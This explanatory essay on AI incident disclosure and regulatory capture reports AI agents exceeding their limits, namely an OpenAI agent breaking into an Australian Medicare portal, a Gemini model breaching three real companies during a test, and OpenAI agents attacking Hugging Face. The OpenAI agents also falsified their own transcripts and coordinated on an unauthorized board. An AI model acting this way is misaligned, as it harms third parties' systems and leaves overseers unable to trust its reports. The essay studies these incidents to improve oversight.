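In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with aggregate figures on health spending. The dates below come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

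| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| September 19 | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |
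| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

(Albanese dated the breach to July 18, but OpenAI and the documents put it in June.)

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". The company disclosed the main facts, including that one of its models had found the flaw, used it to read program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. It also said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and it offered a briefing. But the agency's staff treated the message as one more tip to check.

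KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reported that Albanese called both the delay and the form of the notice unacceptable. The government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on September 22.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the breach and for its response. Fischer and Presta note that the company admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

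The explanation is plausible but doesn't justify a 29-day delay. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, and an early notice might have contained mistakes, but the agency needed very little information to close the hole. Its staff confirmed on September 15 that the hole was real, and until then anyone else who found it could have used it.

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Kwon also said the company would support mandatory reporting. Australia is examining whether it can bring criminal charges. The main American computer-crime law requires prosecutors to prove that the intruder gained access intentionally. Fischer and Presta consider that requirement a poor fit for an agent acting by itself.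 If they are right, F for such a break-in is close to zero in the United States.

### Google and the Gemini break-ins

Google gave a different explanation for its delay. In May 2026 the security firm Irregular tested a Gemini model's hacking skills by asking it to get data from an invented company. The invented company had the same name as a real one, and Irregular had accidentally left the test connected to the internet. In one run the model got into a real company by guessing a password. In two others it got into companies with login details it had found in public code repositories.

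Irregular told Google about the breaches at the end of July. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reported that Google disclosed nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked in mid-September. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reported that Google was by then one of the few big developers that had not disclosed a security lapse.

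Google said it had informed federal authorities and the three companies Gemini had hacked, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. It saw no need to tell the public because the break-ins had done no harm, and it compared them to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its software. Google did not classify the break-ins as misalignment because the model had stopped each time it identified the systems as real, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Jack Cable, who runs the security startup Corridor, replied that models were going out of bounds and carrying out actual cyberattacks.

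The bug-bounty comparison is weak because a company with a bounty program has invited people to attack it. A better argument for Google is that the people who could repair the damage already knew about it. The victims could change their passwords, and Irregular said it had fixed the faults on its side.

Other developers and researchers still lost useful information. Gemini stopped, but in similar tests Claude Opus 4.7 kept going after it suspected that it had reached a real company, and OpenAI's model believed that its target was part of the simulation. Evaluators would want to know why Gemini acted differently, and the comparison even favors Google. But the claim that Gemini stopped for the right reason comes from Google, and nobody outside the company could examine it while the incident was secret.

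The security company Manifold has compiled 59 publicly reported incidents in which AI agents caused harm their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% named the exact model and version. The 70 days include the time before a company noticed anything, so they overstate deliberate delay. However, the list can't include undisclosed incidents.

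### What investors hear

Securities law also requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to tell investors about material events, roughly those that a reasonable investor would consider important. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) tested how many AI incidents reach investors this way.

Researchers took 307 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports, and matched them to 21 listed companies. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following twelve months.

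| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language covered both the technology and the harm involved in only 84 of the 278 cases. In the rest it covered one of them. For example, a company whose chatbot had spread false information might have warned investors about chatbots or about misinformation without connecting the two.

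The seven disclosed incidents mostly involved large sums or legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that bought and sold homes with the help of an algorithm. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. None of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors was disclosed.

Chincholikar and Chawla stress that they did not find concealment. Many of the incidents may have been immaterial, and no general American rule required companies to report AI incidents. Every incident in the sample, including those the companies left out, was already in the news. The study also did not search earnings calls, press releases or company blogs.

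The search seems reliable. The researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the supposedly undisclosed incidents and found no missed disclosure. With a sample that small, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. At that rate across all 300 undisclosed incidents, the disclosed share would rise from 2% to about 9%. The legal consequences category is less reliable, because a second coder classified all three of its cases differently.

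The sample is a poor guide to frontier developers. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, and the study excluded another 243 because they involved private companies, which OpenAI and Anthropic were at the time. The study also could not determine whether companies disclose severe incidents more often than limited ones. They disclosed 2 of 42 severe incidents and 4 of 215 limited ones, and the study would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the rate for severe incidents had reached about 13%.

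Since 2023, American securities rules have required companies to report material cybersecurity incidents promptly. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) draw lessons for AI from that system. A similar rule for AI would help investors, but materiality is a poor threshold for an early warning. A harmless break-in by an AI agent costs a large company almost nothing, yet it may be the best available evidence of what the next model will do.

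### Warnings between rivals

A developer may also keep a warning from its competitors, or send one that they don't believe. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 workshop paper, analyzes both problems using a model of two competing AI companies, each with a private early-warning system. Each company decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

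The model produces what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system stays in a state after the conditions that caused it have changed. In the model, companies set their thresholds for action too high because they fear losing their position in the race, and they keep racing even when the warnings become compelling.

Fear of losing its competitive position can raise the level of risk at which a company will act. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety project costs a company 10 and would prevent a loss of 200 if the danger is real. Without a rival, the project is worthwhile when the danger is more than 5% likely. If the company would also lose a position worth 40 because its rival carried on, the project costs 50 and is worthwhile only above 25%. Suppose both companies are then warned that the danger is 15% likely. If they acted together, neither would fall behind, and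 each would spend 10 to avoid an expected loss of 30. Acting alone would cost 50 to avoid the same expected loss, so neither company starts the project.

Each company gains if the other slows down, so a rival may suspect that a warning exaggerates the danger. Sharing the evidence ought to help, but the paper finds that a company can undermine trust in any evidence the two share if it discloses selectively to make a warning look more severe.

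A rival that suspects a company of raising false alarms may ignore even an honest warning. Suppose the danger is 10% likely before the test, and an honest company raises a warning in 90% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones. A warning then raises the probability to 67%, well above the 25% cutoff. But if the rival suspects that the company would find a way to raise a warning in half of all safe cases, the same warning raises the probability only to 17%, and the rival carries on even if the company was honest.

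In the paper's model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself. This makes it harder for the leading company to give a credible warning, because it will often see a new danger before its competitors have a comparable AI system to test. After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier development and OpenAI expressed a similar view, according to Engadget. A competitor further behind has an obvious reason to ask whether a slowdown would help the leaders.

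Nobody has measured how companies respond to one another's private warnings, so we don't know how strong these effects are in practice. The paper also uses the model to assess whether companies could manipulate existing early-warning systems. It proposes a simple way to score a warning, based on a published safety case for AI scheming (a structured argument that an AI model will not secretly work against its developer).

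*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which even a limited disaster has little effect unless it leads to new liability rules or otherwise changes what the racers stand to gain. A disaster can even speed up the race if a company thinks its own prospects are better than its rival's. The model assumes the loser gets almost nothing, and the result would be weaker if second place were still worth having.

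### When companies report too much

The obvious answer to concealment is a heavier penalty. Banking shows how that can go wrong.

Banks must report transactions that might involve money laundering, and the government uses the reports to decide what to investigate. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts modeled what happens when the government fines a bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal. The bank knows more than the government about how suspicious each transaction is, but it can't prove what it knows. With moderate fines, the bank reports only the transactions that worry it, so investigators can use the reports to focus their work. As the fines rise, the bank protects itself by also reporting transactions it finds less suspicious. In the extreme case it reports everything, and investigators learn no more than if it had reported nothing.

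Takáts found American data consistent with this prediction. After the United States increased pressure on banks, they filed more reports while prosecutions for money laundering fell. Other things also changed in those years, including the government's focus on terrorism, so the pattern doesn't prove the model.

The same fine can lead a company to conceal some incidents and over-report others. For the developer that faces a maximum fine of €600 million, a short notice about a trivial event might cost €1,000 in staff time and do no harm to its reputation. It then has a financial reason to send a notice whenever the chance of a fine for silence is above 1 in 600,000, which covers nearly everything its agents do wrong. Reporting a serious and embarrassing incident still costs €50 million, so the developer has a reason to keep quiet about it if the chance of discovery is below 8%. The regulator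 therefore receives many reports of trivial events and may not learn of the serious incident.

Excess reports would do the most harm to a coordinator with a fixed staff. Suppose its five investigators can examine 250 reports a year. If developers send 200 reports, of which 20 are real warnings, the investigators find all 20. If developers send 2,000 reports that look alike, of which 22 are real warnings, the investigators can examine only one in eight and find about three.

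Volunteers who maintain free software have already had this experience. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, described how the project's seven-person security team was coping with AI-written reports of flaws. The team received only about two reports a week, but each occupied three or four people, sometimes for hours. About 20% of the reports in the first half of 2025 were AI-generated junk, and only about 5% of all reports described a genuine vulnerability.

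In January 2026 Stenberg announced that curl would stop paying cash rewards, to remove the incentive to send in junk reports. Those reporters wanted a reward and Takáts's banks wanted to avoid a fine, but in both cases a report took much less work to send than to read. AI companies can also use AI to write incident notices. Better models may make the notices more accurate, but somebody still has to act on them.

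Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. A fee would discourage trivial reports, but for AI incidents it would also make true warnings more expensive to send. A better rule would penalize developers heavily for concealing a known break-in and lightly or not at all for honestly misjudging a borderline event. Developers would then have less reason to report every oddity to protect themselves, although regulators would have to establish what the developer knew.

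### Protection for those who report

A regulator can also make reporting easier, as American aviation does through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly hit the same mountain after misreading the same kind of instruction. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

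The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a confidential reporting scheme. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA took over the reports. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime or an accident. The FAA can still record that the pilot broke the rules.

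If a similar safe harbor cut the cost of a report from €50 million to €20 million, staying silent would save the developer money on average only when the chance of discovery was below about 3%, down from 8%.

A safe harbor would let some companies escape punishment they deserve. The public might never learn who was responsible, and a company could report quickly to gain protection from a lawsuit. Deadlines and exclusions limit these problems. Under a ten-day rule, OpenAI's notice to Australia would have come too late for protection, because it came at least 29 days after staff had documented the breach. A safe harbor could also waive only the regulator's penalty and leave victims free to sue, but companies would then have less reason to use it.

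Anonymity is harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, so a report without names protects its author. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a detailed account of an agent that broke into a health portal would probably identify its developer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats the purpose of a reporting system and the anonymity of its reporters as separate design choices. The two still affect each other, because a system meant for learning can keep names secret for longer than one meant to hold companies responsible.

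The nonprofit MITRE already runs a website where companies can confidentially share AI incidents. The examples in Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* are malicious acts such as model tampering and voice cloning. A company reporting such an act is usually the victim, so it is much easier for it to be candid than if its own AI agent had caused the intrusion.

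### Employees who speak up

Whistleblower protection raises the chance that a concealed incident is discovered. Suppose 200 employees know about an incident and each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it during the year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is about 18%. If legal protection raises each employee's chance to 0.5%, that chance rises to 63%. The company can respond by telling fewer people. If only 20 employees know, the chance is about 2% without protection and 10% with it, but the company has also excluded people who might have helped fix the problem.

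SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also bars retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, but only if their work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. An engineer on another team who saw in the logs that an agent had broken into a system might have no protection under this law.

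*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a study of how authorities could enforce limits on AI research, favors strong incentives for whistleblowers. It also proposes interviews with researchers, which inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to conduct. Employees who are interviewed don't have to decide whether to come forward, and if ten are interviewed, the company can't easily tell which of them revealed something.

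Keeping an informant's identity secret can weaken accountability, because the regulator may also have to withhold part of the evidence, and the accused company then can't answer it fully. Rewarding informants would bring in more reports, both true and false, and the coordinator would have to investigate them all.

### Letting rivals check

Rivals that distrust each other's warnings could check them. A company could give a competitor's testers controlled access to the model, or let them run the same test on their own systems. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak in roughly this way, and Anthropic could then run the same tasks on other companies' models.

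Checking takes time, though, and rivals may not see a system until its developer releases it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing AI companies whose internal capabilities become observable only after a lag. Warnings about unreleased systems are therefore the hardest for competitors to verify.

Faster checking doesn't always help either. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg, 2026) models two companies in a race that ends in disaster if the technology crosses an unsafe threshold. With low trust between them, they race until the disaster happens. With intermediate trust, they may stop immediately or race to the end, depending on what each expects of the other. Better monitoring can at first make stopping early impossible, because each company would rather wait until it sees the other stop. Stopping early becomes stable again only when monitoring is fast enough. A small improvement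 in transparency could therefore be worse than none, although the model covers only two companies and one shared threshold.

If two rival companies privately confirm a danger and agree on a response, outsiders can't tell whether they acted on the warning or used it as an excuse to agree not to compete. Sharing the evidence may also reveal trade secrets or show a competitor how to build the dangerous capability. A government evaluator could examine the evidence for both companies without sharing it between them, but the companies and the public would then depend on the evaluator's independence.

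## Capture of evaluators and regulators

A government evaluator can settle a dispute between rival developers only if it doesn't depend on either of them. Industry can capture the officials who set thresholds, the experts who run tests and the people who decide what to do with the results.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often welcome regulation because it can keep competitors out. He concluded that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review distinguished two meanings of capture. In the narrow sense, regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that should control them. In the broad sense, special interests influence any kind of government intervention, including by persuading a government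 not to intervene.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) limits capture to policies that go against the public interest and result from industry influence. This excludes bad rules that officials devised by themselves, as well as lobbying that fails or that improves a rule.

Both conditions are hard to establish for AI. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for regulation, so they would disagree about which policies harm the public. A regulator may also have independently chosen a rule that suits a company.

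### How capture changes a warning

Capture can happen in four main ways, and each would affect the hypothetical developer's warning differently. The developer's model broke into 23 of 40 simulated networks, above the threshold of 20. Suppose a public agency now sets the threshold and reviews the results.

Money and lobbying help the company most before anyone runs a test. If the industry persuades lawmakers to set the threshold at thirty networks, the model passes without anyone having to hide anything.

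Staff moving between government and industry can slow regulatory decisions. An official who hopes to work for an AI developer has a reason to avoid conflict with it, and may keep asking for more analysis until the launch date has passed. The developer can also hire a former official who knows whom to call at the agency.

An agency that depends on the developer for information may end up with a test that is too narrow. If its staff can't build simulated networks, they must borrow the developer's, which might include forty ordinary businesses but no hospital or power plant. In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a different problem, "information capture", in which companies send an agency so much technical material that only other well-funded companies can follow the discussion.

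A shared outlook between evaluators and developers softens reports even when nobody acts from self-interest. The two groups have often studied together, go to the same conferences and admire the same researchers. An evaluator who thinks of the developer's staff as careful colleagues may write that the model shows "notable progress" in network attacks, when a stranger would have written that it crossed the threshold. Softened wording is harder for outsiders to detect than a raised threshold that is written into law, because they have to compare the report with the data.

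### What AI policy experts have seen

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think-tank staff, campaigners and grantmakers, mostly in the United States. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

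| Channel of influence | How it works | Interviews, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, formally or at dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Company money and computing power shape what researchers study | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or release only favorable ones | 9 |
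| Status | Officials defer to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies pay for content or host events with news outlets | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that rules would be too weak or that there would be none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's concern.

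Agenda-setting matters most for early warnings because companies wrote the first thresholds. One interviewee said that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. California's SB 53 later required large developers to publish safety frameworks but left the contents to them.

The counts show how many people mentioned a channel, not how much it changed any policy. The list probably prompted some of the answers, and the researchers did not choose their interviewees at random. The interviews took place before any of the governments concerned was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so they provide little evidence about how companies influence inspectors.

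Nine interviewees described companies withholding information, but only one described them flooding officials with it. For AI, the information capture that worried Wagner therefore seems less common than secrecy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result from 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. Because it covered only public comments, it can't show what companies told officials privately or which test results they withheld.

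### Money and changed mandates since 2024

AI companies and their investors have since put far more money into elections. In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safety rules. These donations give politicians a reason to care what AI companies think of a regulator, but they don't prove capture, since a donor's candidates can lose and a company can pay to promote a rule that serves the public.

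The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Mehta writes that the change shifted the institute toward standards and innovation and concentrated its evaluations on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. If government evaluators concentrate on those risks, the government is less likely to warn about early signs that a model is escaping human control.

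It is less clear that industry caused the change. The Trump administration had already revoked President Biden's AI order and preferred fewer rules, so it might have refocused the institute without lobbying. In that case, this would not be capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, though the effect on a warning would be the same.

The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, whose work includes promoting AI and enforcing the rules on it. An office of that size has to rely heavily on what developers choose to explain. It can demand information, as it did from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, but it needs people who can tell whether the answers are complete.

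Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies' evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques have an ulterior function as tools of legal influence. For example, a developer with an impressive set of internal tests can tell lawmakers that outside tests are unnecessary. The internal tests may still be useful, since the same test can find a real danger and help the developer avoid outside inspection.

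Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, are much more pessimistic than the experts of 2024. They identified 249 instances of what they consider mechanisms of capture and want policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* lists some of the methods, including retaliation against whistleblowers and researchers, jobs for former policymakers, and officials who own shares in companies they regulate. The count shows that these methods are in use, but not how often they changed a decision.

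### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep evaluators honest comes from Indian factories. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants choose and pay their auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement for two years on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions.

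Half of the plants carried on as before. For the other half, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technicians made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

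Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but technicians who measured the same plants found that only 41% did. Auditors reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit for 73% of plants, while technicians found readings in that band at only 19%. Across all pollutants, the share of compliant readings was about 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the technicians' measurements.

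The new arrangement cut that gap by about 80%, to roughly 5 points. Some auditors worked for both groups of plants at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new terms. Average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, polluted less.

Under the old system, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for false reports. But the regulator barely looked at the reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Proper measurements would have cost more than that for most plants, so some auditors probably never took all the readings.

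A rough calculation shows why repeat measurements matter. A team could audit at most 15 plants, which would bring in 360,000 rupees a year at the average price. A team that reported honestly might lose one client, worth 24,000 rupees. If technicians repeated one reading in five and the regulator decertified every team they caught, a false report would carry an expected loss of 72,000 rupees. Without repeat measurements, the expected loss from decertification would be close to zero.

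Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show which mattered most, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The reform was also easier than it would be for AI. A technician can measure the same chimney again two weeks later, whereas a second AI evaluator needs the same version of the model and the same access to repeat a test. Gujarat's regulator also acted on bad news, and had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. An honest report on an AI model achieves much less if nobody has to act on it.

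### Boeing's in-house certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve parts of an aircraft on the government's behalf. The FAA doesn't have enough staff to examine every part itself, and Boeing's engineers know Boeing's aircraft best.

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor had caused new flight-control software to push the nose down. Investigators for a House committee found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of the software and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives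 who replied said they had experienced undue pressure.

Boeing had therefore measured the danger years before the crashes, and some of the people who knew about it were responsible for protecting the public. But Boeing paid their salaries, and their managers had an aircraft to deliver. Congress kept the system in 2020 because the FAA still could not do all the work itself. It did give the agency more control over who represents it and set penalties for managers who interfere. The internal checking teams in the White House accord of September 2026 would face a similar conflict, without the legal authority of the FAA's representatives.

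### The investigation at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the investigation to events between July 7 and July 13. The formal period began on June 26, but nearly all the records the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the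 misbehavior.

| What the investigators had | What they lacked or left out |
|---|---|
| Six days at OpenAI, after an initial plan for two | Earlier incidents in training, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems |
| About 1,300 agent transcripts with the agents' reasoning | The ability to run the main model involved |
| More than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged | Direct access to OpenAI's systems to look for more data |
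| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern, and how training had produced it |
| Free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 | Whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes were adequate |

METR took no payment for the investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. It allowed the investigators to quote the agents' raw reasoning only thirty times, although their private version had more than 100 excerpts. The investigators state that the report mentions any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

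The result doesn't look like a whitewash. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also studied how to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small falsifications.

The danger of capture came more from OpenAI's control over what the investigators could see. On their first visit, they worked with transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the attack. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied another 1,196, some of which overlapped with the roughly 285 they already had. The investigators had no power to demand more access, and they would have published a much less detailed account if OpenAI had held them to the original two days.

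The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their tools. There were too many long transcripts for them to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators could not rule out that the agents had lied to them.

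Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Few evaluators are this candid, and the footnote shows how dependence on access can soften a report even when the developer doesn't pay the evaluator.

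OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment by Wijk and colleagues informed the company's analysis. But they did not see the report before it was published, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims. A reader could easily assume that they had approved the report.

METR had asked for much more. It wanted outside researchers to lead or closely review such investigations, run the models involved and study the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In November, California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general said that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, but a state can use a lawsuit to demand evidence the company did not offer to the outsiders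 it invited.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. This could make evaluators less dependent on data the companies select, but the companies still choose the evaluators.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against such arrangements, saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture has more to lose from a quarrel than the Gujarat auditors had, because its evaluation fee is only part of what it could earn from Anthropic.

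OpenAI signed agreements in November with the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can interview and may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons. METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms give them less access than promised.

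Apollo did obtain some useful protections. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

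Those protections help only if employees are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Employees who believe the account will tell evaluators less, even if it is wrong.

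### When the government misuses the warnings

A regulator can be dangerous even if it is independent of the industry. Mehta warns that a coordinator with detailed reports on every developer could use the reports to spy on companies' capabilities, pressure companies to work with intelligence services, demand hidden access to their models or punish those that have fallen out of favor. Because the reports would describe weaknesses in each company's systems, they would be valuable for purposes other than safety.

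The US government has already put pressure on a developer. In early 2026, the Department of Defense labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute about military uses of its models. A federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction on March 26, as LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* recounts. Less than three months later, the government issued the order that took Fable 5 offline and gave no specific reasons in writing.

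Neither case shows that officials misused a safety report. A preliminary injunction is not a final judgment, and the Fable 5 order may have been an honest mistake. But a company in Anthropic's position would have good reason to worry about who will read its next report. If developers expect punishment, they will send the coordinator fewer true warnings, even if it never abuses one.

A voluntary system offers limited protection. Mehta points out that a later government could make the system compulsory and take over the reporting channels that companies had built for a friendlier government.

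### Rules that only large companies can afford

Compliance costs can also make regulation favor the largest companies, even if nobody intends it. Suppose tests, audits and reports cost every developer $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on them, but a company with $20 million would spend 25%. The smaller company might close or sell itself to the larger one. The government would then have fewer independent developers to compare a warning against.

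Dickinson argues that laws written for a particular technology usually entrench established companies, and prefers to rely on general law, such as liability for harm and fraud law. But courts mostly apply liability after someone has been harmed, so it is a poor substitute for an early warning.

The problem may also be smaller for frontier AI than for other industries. An economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers. California's SB 53, for example, applies its main duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Mehta proposes tying requirements to capability and size, giving grants to academic and nonprofit developers, and providing free compliance software.

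Some interviewees feared the opposite problem with exemptions, that large developers would shift the duties onto the businesses that use their models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a rule that applies only to those businesses and finds that weak standards can make AI less safe than no regulation. The developer may, for instance, do less safety work because it expects its customers to make up the difference. In the model, suitable standards for both developers and businesses improve safety and performance.

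### Remedies and their critics

Cooling-off periods make officials wait before joining a company they have overseen. Mehta would combine these periods with public records of private meetings. But government needs people who understand frontier AI, and many of them will not take a public job if it rules out their next one. Wei and colleagues also heard that government ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to recognize a conflict of interest.

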